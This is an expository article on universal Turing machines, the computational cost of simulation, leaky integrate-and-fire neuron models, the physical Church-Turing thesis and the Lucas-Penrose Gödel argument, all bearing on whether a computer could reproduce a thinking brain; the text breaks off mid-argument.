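# Universal Turing machines and brain simulation: whether a general-purpose computer could think, and at what cost

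## Turing machines, universal machines and brains

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can do the work of any other Turing machine when given that machine's rules as data. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. If some step-by-step calculation reproduces what a brain does, then a universal machine with enough memory and time can carry it out. Brain simulation is the attempt to write and run such a calculation. Researchers have got furthest with worms and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough to map completely. A few laboratories have instead wired living neurons to electronic chips.

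### A machine with four rules

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person doing sums on squared paper. He argued that such a person can take in only a limited number of symbols at once and has only a finite number of distinguishable states of mind. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A machine with the same limits can therefore do the person's calculations. It works on an endless tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol from a finite list. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what the machine writes on the square, whether it moves one square left or right or stays put, and which state it enters next.

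Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 by turns for ever. It needs four rules:

| State | Square holds | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | 0 | right | q2 |
| q2 | blank | blank | right | q3 |
| q3 | blank | 1 | right | q4 |
| q4 | blank | blank | right | q1 |

The machine starts in state q1 on an empty tape. It prints 0, moves right and enters q2. In q2 it leaves the square blank, moves right and enters q3. In q3 it prints 1, moves right and enters q4. In q4 it leaves the square blank, moves right and returns to q1. After eight steps the tape holds 0, blank, 1, blank, 0, blank, 1, blank. Turing kept every other square free because longer computations need room for rough notes.

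A table with a single state produces the same sequence if one rule may contain two moves. On a blank square this machine prints 0; on a 0 it moves two squares right and prints 1; on a 1 it moves two squares right and prints 0. It doesn't need the other states because the last digit on the tape determines the next one. So two machines can give identical output and work differently inside, a difference that matters much more for brains than for printing digits.

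### Rules as data

Turing then turned the rule table itself into a string of symbols. State number *i* becomes the letter D followed by *i* letters A. A blank becomes D, the figure 0 becomes DC and the figure 1 becomes DCC. The letters L, R and N stand for a move left, a move right and no move. The top rule of the table above then reads DADDCRDAA, which breaks up as DA (in state 1), D (on a blank), DC (write 0), R (move right), DAA (enter state 2). The whole machine comes out as

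`DADDCRDAA;DAADDRDAAA;DAAADDCCRDAAAA;DAAAADDRDA;`

Replacing each letter and semicolon with a digit turns the same machine's description into a single number, 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Anyone who has the number can recover the table.

The universal machine starts with a string like this on its tape. After the string, it keeps a running record of the imitated machine's tape contents, current square and state, all in the same code. The universal machine then repeats one cycle.

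1. It finds the current state and scanned symbol in the latest record, for instance DA followed by D.
2. It compares them with the opening of one coded rule after another until it finds a match, here DADDCRDAA.
3. If the rule calls for a 0 or a 1, it prints that figure as output.
4. It writes out a fresh record with the new symbol, the new position and the new state, and returns to the start of the cycle.

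According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a universal machine can be built from operations that find, mark, compare, copy and erase strings of letters, each of which needs only a small rule table. The universal machine's own table never changes, so one gives it different work by changing the string it reads.

Turing proved that the universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) criticizes philosophers of mind for often treating this as a proof about every possible machine. Turing argued for, but did not prove, the separate claim known as the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following a step-by-step method. He also used the universal machine to prove that no Turing machine can determine from a machine's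 description, in every case, whether that machine will go on printing figures for ever.

An ordinary computer works like a universal Turing machine. Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, contrasts it with a simple calculator that can only add. The calculator's wiring embodies the method of addition, so the method can't be separated from the machine. A general-purpose computer embodies only a method for carrying out rules. It takes as input a program and the data the program works on, and a program for adding is just one of countless programs it can run.

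Engineers took some years to reach this arrangement. Operators of ENIAC, an early American computer, set up each calculation with switches and cables. In 1951 the physicist Douglas Hartree told BBC radio listeners that most of the newer machines kept numbers and instructions in the same store and in the same form, so that they differed only in how they were used. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reproduces the passage. Hartree's description also fits Turing's tape. Turing had called such computers practical versions of his machine in 1947, although historians doubt that they were designed directly from his 1936 paper.

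The remaining difference is that a computer has limited memory, while a Turing machine's tape is endless. This does not matter for a calculation that fits in the computer's memory, and a larger one requires adding more. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some calculations a Turing machine could finish would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Calling a problem "computable" therefore means only that it could be solved with unlimited memory and time.

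### What universality costs in time

Universality concerns what a machine can compute, not how fast it computes. Computer scientists have worked out how much slower a universal machine is than the machine it imitates. They usually study Turing machines with several tapes, each with its own reading head. Extra tapes don't let a machine compute anything new, but they save a lot of moving back and forth along the tape. The slowdown arises because a universal machine has a fixed number of tapes and must imitate machines with any number.

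A machine with only one tape may need on the order of *T*² steps to imitate a *T*-step computation by a machine with several tapes. Hennie and Stearns showed in 1966, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, that two tapes reduce this to about *T* log *T*. Their machine stores the contents of all the imitated tapes as parallel tracks on one tape and keeps the symbols under the imitated heads in one home column. When an imitated head moves, the machine slides the contents of that track instead. Sliding a whole track could take *T* moves for each imitated step, or *T*² in total, so Hennie and Stearns divided each track into zones that double in size with distance from the home column and left spare room in each. Most slides then move only a few symbols near the home column.

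A slide that reaches the *i*-th zone takes about 2^*i* moves, but because of the spare room, at most about one slide in 2^*i* has to reach that far. Each size of zone therefore accounts for roughly (*T* / 2^*i*) × 2^*i* = *T* moves over the whole run. There are about log *T* sizes, which gives a total of *T* log *T*. The textbook *Proof of Theorem 1.9* applies the same technique to a universal machine, with a constant multiplier that depends on the machine being simulated. For a computation of 10^15 steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 50, so the universal machine needs about 50 times as many steps, before multiplying by that constant, whereas squaring the number of steps would give 10^30.

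This result compares tape machines only with each other. Real computers can jump to any address in memory, while a tape machine must wind through everything in between. *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives strong evidence that a multi-tape machine needs nearly the square of the time to imitate a computer with such direct access. The theorem lets both machines consult the same source of random answers, so it is not an unconditional proof. A brain simulation would run on real hardware, so what matters in practice is the number of operations it would need there, which the theory of universality does not tell us. A program that took a century to simulate one second of brain activity would satisfy Turing's definition as well as one that kept pace with the brain.

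### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical signals. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels along a thin fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and neuroscientists attribute much of learning to these changes.

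A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. It runs on about 20 watts, which is about a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron and about half a kilowatt-hour per day.

Estimates of the number of synapses span a tenfold range because researchers have examined so little tissue at the necessary resolution. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest human sample as about one cubic millimetre of cortex. A mouse sample of the same size holds some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or about 4,400 per neuron. That is well within the human range, though mouse cortex is an imperfect guide to a whole human brain. The number of neurons is also not very informative by itself, since elephants have an estimated 257 billion, three times the human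 figure.

A brain resembles a digital computer in one respect, which is that a neuron either fires a spike or does not. But the voltages between spikes, the timing of spikes and the strength of synapses all vary smoothly. Hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and signalling chemicals that spread through the tissue may also matter. A simulation has to leave some of this out. Its level of detail depends on whether it represents whole neurons, pieces of neurons, the channels in their membranes or single molecules. Which level is enough remains an open empirical question, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge.

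### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", terms people often use interchangeably, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. In their usage, a simulation matches the outputs of the original, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reach them in the same way. An emulation matches the outputs by going through the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of detail.

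Their example is a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not remove this difference, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

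Turing described two machines that print the same sequence of 0s and 1s, one with four states and one with a single state. The one-state machine simulates the four-state machine, since it prints the same figures but works differently. The universal machine emulates another machine at the level of detail of its rule table, because it also writes down every state that machine passes through.

These terms have narrower meanings when applied to brains. A brain simulation is a program that computes how the parts of a brain change over time, at a stated level of detail. The diary model is not a brain simulation, because nothing in it corresponds to a neuron or a synapse. A brain emulation is a brain simulation that also reproduces the original's internal causal steps. An emulation may still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against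 recordings from the living animal. They also reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of the neurons.

### Two senses of thinking

In the functional sense, "thinking" means the processes by which a system reasons, plans, learns and solves problems. The word can also refer to conscious experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Someone with a toothache has an experience even if they aren't solving a problem. A program that plans a route across a city does solve a problem, but few people would suppose that it feels anything.

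Turing's approach is close to the functional sense. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to settle the question "Can machines think?" by surveying how people use the words. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game tests only outputs, so it would not distinguish a simulation from an emulation.

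Hartree took a harder line in the 1951 broadcast that Jones reproduces. He argued that even a computer that altered its own instructions was working "literally and blindly and without thinking", because a programmer had thought out every step beforehand. This objection depends on where the rules come from, so it is somewhat weaker against a brain simulation, whose programmer supplies rules for neurons and synapses but need not know how the simulated brain will solve a problem.

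Neither argument covers conscious experience. Researchers can check whether a simulated brain learns a task, and whether it does so by the same steps as the original, but they have no agreed test for whether it feels anything. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. Estimates of operations, memory and power also concern thinking in the functional sense, and a machine could meet them all without settling whether it is conscious.

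The subject comes down to three questions. Could a general-purpose computer reproduce a thinking brain? How much computation and energy would that take? Would another approach, perhaps using living neurons instead of simulating them, take less?

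## The argument that a computer could reproduce a thinking brain

The argument that a general-purpose computer could reproduce a thinking brain has five premises.

1. The brain does the thinking.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. Some step-by-step calculation gives the brain's behaviour to the accuracy that matters for thinking.
4. A universal machine can carry out that calculation.
5. Whatever reproduces the process of thinking also thinks.

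If all five premises are true, a universal machine with the right program would think, in the functional sense. This conclusion is about what is possible in principle, so it could be true even if nobody ever wrote the program or built a large enough computer.

Turing (1951) made most of this argument in *Can digital computers think?*, a radio talk for the BBC Third Programme on 15 May. He explained that a digital computer can replace any rival design of calculating machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. It can be programmed to work out what answers the other machine would print, and then print them. So if any machine deserves to be called a brain, a suitably programmed computer does too. And if the brains of animals and people are a sort of machine, a computer can be made to behave like one.

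Turing admitted that one could reasonably challenge several of the assumptions. *Can Digital Computers Think?* states that the imitated machine must be one "whose behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation", which is close to premise 3. The computer also needs enough speed and storage. Turing thought existing machines might be fast enough but would need at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester computer. A year earlier he had given that machine's storage as 165,000 binary digits, so a hundred times as much is about 17 million. That now looks very low, since storing one binary digit per human synapse would take at least 10^14.

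Turing considered the missing program a deeper problem than the missing storage. He compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. The writer lacks paper, and wouldn't know what to write even with enough of it.

### Which objection attacks which premise

Some people deny that the brain does the thinking (premise 1). Turing (1950) discussed the view that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. He replied that this limits God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine. The mathematical physicist John Baez raised a milder objection in a comment on Elwes's blog post *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, that a brain cut off from a body and its surroundings is not much like a person. Simulating a body and some surroundings as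 well can meet this objection, which takes more computation but leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

Anyone who thinks the mind has a non-physical ingredient rejects premise 2, that the brain is a physical system, or at least denies that the brain's physics fully explains the mind. Turing took one form of this objection seriously. He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and that accepting it would cast doubt on the idea that our bodies move according to known physical laws. Few scientists accept that evidence today.

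Other critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that any calculation could reproduce its behaviour (premise 3), either because brains do something no Turing machine can do or because they depend on chance. Elwes ranks four possibilities from most to least likely: the mind is computable, it has an essential element of randomness, it has an extra metaphysical ingredient, and the brain can do something no Turing machine can.

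Objections about how much time and memory a simulation would need concern premise 4, that a universal machine can run the calculation. They are serious in practice, but they don't refute the premise, which assumes unlimited time and memory. The dispute over whether a simulated thinker really thinks concerns premise 5. The philosopher John Searle, for instance, accepted that a computer could simulate the brain's operations but denied that this would be enough to make it think.

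### What the Church-Turing thesis leaves out

Premise 4 has the best support of the five. Given the Church-Turing thesis, if there is a step-by-step method for calculating a brain's behaviour, a universal machine can follow it. But the thesis gives no reason to think that such a method exists, because Turing's argument was about what a clerk could calculate with pencil and paper, not about how neurons behave.

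Philosophers have often missed this gap. Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, collected examples. Searle wrote in 1992 that it "follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1983 that one can assume "with some safety" that what the mind-brain does is computable, and used the thesis to conclude that a computer could simulate it. Their assumption is premise 3, and the thesis supports only the step from there to premise 4.

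Copeland warns that neither the Church-Turing thesis nor anything Turing or Church proved implies that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. Adding that the brain obeys rules, or that science can explain it, is not enough to establish this, because a rule can be mathematically exact and still involve one of the infinitely many functions that no Turing machine can compute. If computable functions completely describe a brain's activity, and its inputs are also computable, then a Turing machine can simulate it exactly. Copeland considers it an open question whether a completed neuroscience would use only computable functions.

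A common reply is that different definitions of computation agree. In the 1930s, Turing's machines, Alonzo Church's system of repeated substitutions and several other definitions of calculation turned out to cover the same functions. Elwes adds that cellular automata, neural networks and even quantum computers compute nothing that a Turing machine can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the early definitions were all meant to capture what a person can calculate, so their agreement is evidence about people. Elwes's list is better evidence because it includes machines. But people defined these systems by rules they could write down, and nobody wrote down the rules for the brain. As Copeland argues in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, nothing known so far rules out that the brain computes something a Turing machine cannot.

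### The physical thesis

The physical Church-Turing thesis would close the gap. This is the claim that a Turing machine can compute the behaviour of any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. If it is true and the brain is a finite physical system, premise 3 follows. Copeland would prefer another name for the thesis, since neither Church nor Turing proposed it, but this one is still used.

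In 1980, the logician Robin Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, tried to establish something similar for machines. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, describe his two main physical assumptions: a machine's smallest parts have a minimum size, and no influence travels faster than light. Gandy also assumed that the parts come in a limited number of types and that each change depends only on what is nearby.

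The argument is roughly that, during one short step, a part can be affected only by things within a certain distance. That region has room for a limited number of parts, which can be arranged in a limited number of ways. A finite table can therefore list what happens next in every case, and a Turing machine can use it to update the device part by part. The conclusion fails without such limits. Gandy pointed out that Newtonian mechanics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, permits machines that no Turing machine can match.

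Gandy's argument covers only machines that change in definite steps and without randomness. He excluded analogue machines, and a neuron's voltage varies smoothly, so the argument doesn't apply to the brain as neuroscientists usually describe it. Copeland and colleagues think it fails even for the machines it was meant to cover, and they treat Gandy's conclusion as an open empirical hypothesis. One counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a hypothetical computer that uses the way gravity slows time, which has little bearing on brains.

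Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed more broadly that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart, even statistically. Turing's machine does not meet this standard for classical physics, because a continuous quantity has more possible values than there are finite strings of symbols to put on a tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could meet it. That computer calculates exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine.

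The other way around the difficulty is to require any desired accuracy instead of perfection, which gives the physical thesis as stated above. For example, no Turing machine can add two arbitrary real-valued voltages exactly, because most real numbers have no finite description. But if each voltage is known to within a thousandth of a millivolt, their sum is known to within two thousandths, and more precise inputs can make the sum as precise as desired.

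Deutsch gave this kind of principle the same status as the conservation of energy. No single experiment can refute it, but physicists can check whether their well-tested theories obey it. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), nobody had derived even an approximate, quantum version from the laws of physics, partly because physicists do not know all the laws. In particular, they lack a theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity.

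Baez proved in *Recursivity in Quantum Mechanics* (1983) that the quantum behaviour over time of any number of particles interacting through electric forces is computable. This result supports the argument and is the most relevant to brains, because neurons consist of electrons and atomic nuclei, and electric forces account for most of their chemistry.

Some results count against the argument, though they look remote from neurons. *Computing Solutions of Schrödinger Equations on Unbounded Domains* (Becker and Hansen, 2020) shows that no general algorithm solves certain classes of quantum equations on infinite regions of space. This is compatible with Baez's proof, which covers one particular force law. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start in a computable state and develop into an uncomputable one. Nobody knows whether such a starting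 state is physically possible. According to nLab's *computable physics*, Weihrauch and Zhong argued that Pour-El and Richards used the wrong definition of computability for physics, and that the wave equation is computable under a better one.

A computer that can simulate a system may still be unable to answer every question about it. A universal machine can imitate any Turing machine step by step, but no Turing machine can determine in every case whether the imitated machine will ever stop. Similarly, a computer might simulate a brain minute by minute even if no method could determine whether that brain would ever have a particular idea.

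Premise 3 is also weaker than the physical thesis. It requires only that brains at body temperature be computable to the accuracy that matters for thinking, so it could still be true if black holes turned out to be uncomputable.

### One neuron, step by step

The leaky integrate-and-fire model of a single neuron illustrates what it takes to compute something to any desired accuracy. It is a point neuron, a model that treats the whole cell as one voltage with a firing threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues rank point neurons as more realistic than the units of ordinary artificial neural networks but less realistic than models that divide the cell into compartments.

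Let *V* be the neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts (mV). Incoming current pushes the voltage up while charge leaks out through the membrane. The equation is

τ d*V*/d*t* = *D* − *V*

where *D* is the drive, the voltage at which the neuron would settle if it never fired, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly it gets there. When *V* reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and *V* returns to zero. Take a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), a threshold of 15 mV and a steady drive of 20 mV. Starting from rest, the exact solution is

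*V*(*t*) = 20 (1 − e^(−*t*/20))

The voltage reaches 15 mV when e^(−*t*/20) has fallen to one quarter, that is, after 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 ms.

A computer simulating a network usually has no exact solution to work from, because each neuron's input keeps changing. It advances in small steps instead. The simplest method works out how fast the voltage is rising now, assumes that the rate holds for the whole step, and adds the result:

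new *V* = *V* + (step / 20) × (20 − *V*)

With steps of 5 ms, the neuron's voltage covers a quarter of the remaining distance to 20 mV each time, rising to 5, 8.75, 11.56, 13.67 and then 15.25 mV. It passes the threshold on the fifth step, so the computer records a spike at 25 ms, which is 2.7 ms too early, though shorter steps reduce this error.

| Step | Steps to first spike | Computed time | Error |
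|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 5 | 25 ms | 2.7 ms early |
| 1 ms | 28 | 28 ms | 0.3 ms late |
| 0.1 ms | 277 | 27.7 ms | 0.03 ms early |

The error changes sign because two inaccuracies have opposite effects. The real voltage rises more slowly as each step goes on, so the method overestimates it and the simulated neuron tends to fire early. But the method can register a spike only at the end of a step, which tends to make the spike late. With 1 ms steps, the voltage after 27 ms is 14.993 mV, just short of the threshold, so the simulated neuron doesn't fire until 28 ms.

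Each step takes only a subtraction, two multiplications or divisions, an addition and a comparison, all of which a Turing machine can do. Small enough steps can achieve any desired accuracy, though smaller steps mean more of them. So premise 3 is true for this model. Whether it is true of a real neuron depends on whether equations of this sort, however elaborate, capture everything in the neuron that matters for thinking, which arithmetic cannot settle.

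### Small errors with large effects

Turing saw that smooth variation in the nervous system posed a problem. A digital computer jumps between definite states, but he conceded in 1950 that nerves do not work this way. Anyone who slightly misjudges the strength of an impulse reaching a neuron may be badly wrong about the impulse that leaves it.

The model neuron behaves this way. With a steady drive of 14.9 mV, its voltage levels off below the threshold and it never fires. With 15.1 mV, it fires after about 100 ms.

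Turing answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. When asked for the value of π, it gives a slightly wrong answer. A digital computer can't predict the exact answer, but it can give the right sort of answer, for example by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

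That is good enough for Turing's question-and-answer game, but a brain emulation would also need the right kind of spikes and voltages inside the simulation.

Small errors matter most in a chaotic system, where they grow exponentially. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If errors in a simulated network grew tenfold every 100 ms (a figure chosen only for illustration), an error of a millionth of a millivolt would become a millivolt in 600 ms. Six more decimal places would delay this by another 600 ms, and following the network for an hour would take about 36,000 extra digits for every quantity.

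That is a finite number, so chaos alone does not make the calculation impossible for a universal machine. But chaos would prevent anyone from forecasting a particular living brain for long, because nobody could measure the starting voltages to thousands of decimal places, and the random motion of molecules would disturb them almost at once.

### How closely a simulation has to match

When an experimenter presents the same stimulus to an animal twice, a neuron in its brain rarely fires at exactly the same moments both times. Ion channels open and close partly by chance, and a spike arriving at a synapse sometimes releases no neurotransmitter. Yet the animal usually recognises the stimulus both times, so whatever its recognition depends on must survive these differences.

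This suggests a standard for "the accuracy that matters". A simulation is accurate enough if it differs from the brain by less than the brain differs from itself across repeated trials. Any finer detail is lost in the brain's own noise, so the brain cannot rely on it.

Suppose a real neuron fires its first spike at 27.7 ms on average, with a typical scatter of 1 ms from trial to trial. With 5 ms steps, the simulated spike comes 2.7 ms early, well outside the scatter. With 1 ms steps, it comes 0.3 ms late, which is too small an error to detect from a single trial. By this standard, 0.1 ms steps would add little, and they take ten times as much computation as 1 ms steps.

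It is not enough for each error to be small, because a constant error, unlike random scatter, does not average out. If every simulated neuron fires 0.3 ms late, a circuit that pools thousands of them will be late too, even though the scatter of a real circuit would largely cancel. Over a full second of steady drive, the exact model neuron fires 36 times, the version with 1 ms steps 35 times and the version with 5 ms steps 40 times. The simulation also has to match the whole pattern of results over many runs, including averages and the relations between neurons. Another commenter on Elwes's post suggests much the same for chaotic systems, comparing whole collections of runs instead of single ones.

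The other qualification is that some of the variation between trials isn't noise. An animal may be more alert the second time, or may have learned something from the first. A simulation ought to reproduce those changes, and an experimenter who counts them as noise will set the standard too low. The right comparison would be between two runs of the same brain from the same state. Nobody can return a brain to an earlier state, so researchers have to estimate how much of the variation is noise.

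### What imitation randomness can do

If the brain's noise comes partly from quantum events, it may be random in the strict sense that nothing beforehand determines it. Turing mentioned in the 1951 broadcast that the physicist Arthur Eddington had used quantum indeterminacy to argue that predicting a brain is impossible even in theory. Philosophers still dispute whether true randomness would refute the physical Church-Turing thesis. The answer depends largely on what a simulation is required to do. It cannot calculate the outcome of a truly random event in advance, but it may be able to calculate the probabilities. Deutsch's definition requires no more than this, since it treats two random machines as equivalent if their outputs have the same probabilities.

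A simulation needs random numbers to act on those probabilities. Ordinary programs use a pseudo-random source, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers with no obvious pattern. Turing remarked that choosing according to the digits of π would look much like throwing a die. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for an untried number.

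A pseudo-random source can stand in for the brain's noise wherever only the statistics matter. If a synapse releases its chemical on 30 per cent of spikes, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and releases the simulated chemical when the number is below 0.3. The source must not introduce patterns of its own or start repeating during the simulation. A generator with 64 binary digits of internal state must repeat after at most 2^64 numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A simulation that drew one number per millisecond for each of 10^15 synapses would reach that limit in 18 seconds. The limit is easily raised, since doubling the state to 128 digits extends the time to some ten trillion years.

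A pseudo-random generator cannot reproduce the particular sequence of chance events that occurs in a particular brain. A simulated person and the original might start out identical and soon make different choices, just as the original might if the same morning could be repeated. The generator's numbers are also predictable in principle, since anyone who knows the program and the seed can replay the whole run. If thinking required undetermined events, the generator would not supply them. For that case, *Can Digital Computers Think?* suggests connecting the computer to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Turing did not think this necessary, because a machine can appear quite random to anyone who doesn't know how it is built.

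## Could brains do something no Turing machine can?

Premise 3, that some step-by-step calculation gives the brain's behaviour accurately enough, would be false if thinking relied on an uncomputable process, one whose results no Turing machine could work out. The standard example of an uncomputable function is the halting function, which is 1 for every Turing machine that eventually stops and 0 for every one that runs for ever. Chance alone would not make the premise false. An endless series of coin tosses almost certainly differs from anything a Turing machine could print, but coin tosses can't be relied on for the right answer to any question, and a simulation can use random tosses too.

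Arguments that brains can do something no Turing machine can have drawn on the abilities of mathematicians, the smooth variation of voltages and synapses, and quantum physics.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false and the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

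The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned roughly as follows.

1. A machine that follows fixed rules can produce as true only the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
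4. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle. The argument concerns thinking in the functional sense, because it is about which truths a mathematician can establish, not what doing mathematics feels like.

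Giving the machine its Gödel sentence as an extra axiom doesn't help, since the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Programming it to add such sentences forever doesn't help either, because the program for adding them is itself a finite rule, and Gödel's method applies to the whole system, including that rule. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way, not all machines at once. Lucas replied that one at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to name a particular machine that equals it. That is a fair answer, provided the mathematician can see that the sentence is true.

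Most critics reject this step. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe this of ordinary arithmetic. But the system in question is supposed to contain all of the mathematician's reasoning, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the formula that expresses its own consistency. If mathematicians were machines, one would therefore expect them to be unable to prove their own consistency, and so unable to establish their own Gödel sentence.

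Lucas admitted that "there is no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are more like occasional malfunctions, because an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction give up one side of it. He also argued that we must assume our own consistency to think at all, that we can argue for it informally, and that we can resolve to remove contradictions as we find them.

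This doesn't mean we know that we are consistent. We can resolve to remove contradictions, but we can't remove those that nobody has found. Lucas's own example is naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. A programmer could also give a machine the same working assumption and the same habit of withdrawing mistakes. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a mailing list post by an AI researcher, describes an imaginary dialogue the researcher once wrote, in which a program offers to use any version of arithmetic its human opponent likes if the human will supply the confidence that that arithmetic is consistent.

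*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) challenges the argument in another way. Gödel's consistency formula is a single statement about all numbers, which in some unusual models of arithmetic include extra "numbers" that don't encode any real proof. Artemov instead gives a method for proving that any given actual derivation does not end in 0 = 1, and proves that the method always works. Ordinary arithmetic can formalise all of this. On this older notion of consistency, which Artemov traces to the mathematician David Hilbert, a formal system can prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem still holds, so there is a sentence the machine can't prove. But Lucas could no longer treat proving one's own consistency as something only minds can do.

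### Could mathematicians recognise their own program?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he first concluded that no formal system we could know to be sound (to prove only truths) captures human mathematical reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this, but observes in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that our reasoning could still follow a sound system whose soundness we can't recognise.

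Penrose replied that we would recognise it, because we could see that each axiom was true and each rule of inference valid. Chalmers objected that a program simulating a whole brain would be a huge calculation that takes in a statement and eventually gives an answer, and would not look like a list of axioms and rules.

In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) describes such a program in detail. It simulates the physics of Penrose's brain. A second program turns English questions into signals in the simulated auditory nerve, and a third checks the signals to the simulated vocal cords for an announcement that Penrose is convinced some Turing machine will never halt. Together the programs output judgments about mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them. But Penrose could not tell by inspecting the programs that these judgments were even consistent. Reading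 one number for each of 10^14 synapses, at one number per second, would take about three million years. Maudlin's program would take far longer to read because it describes every particle.

Penrose might still learn from neuroscientists that the program was an accurate copy of his brain, and infer that it was as sound as he was. Chalmers and Maudlin both reply that this would be empirical knowledge from outside the system. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove by its own means, but doesn't prevent it from learning more through observation.

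*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that avoids this problem, and Chalmers considers it the better one. Penrose (1996) restates it in a reply to critics. Suppose a system F contains every method of proof available to human mathematicians. A mathematician who supposes "I am F" will conclude that F is sound, because mathematicians trust their own methods. Adding "I am F" to F gives a larger system, F′. On the same supposition, F′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence is true. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence. But the mathematician has just derived it using only F's methods and the supposition "I am F", which is all that F′ contains. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that nobody is F, whatever F is.

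Chalmers, adapting a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, replies that the contradiction comes from the mathematicians' certainty that they are sound, and would arise even if their minds were not computable. Take any reasoner who can do arithmetic, can draw simple inferences, knows what it believes and is certain that it never believes a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G", which the reasoner can construct by Gödel's method. It can then argue:

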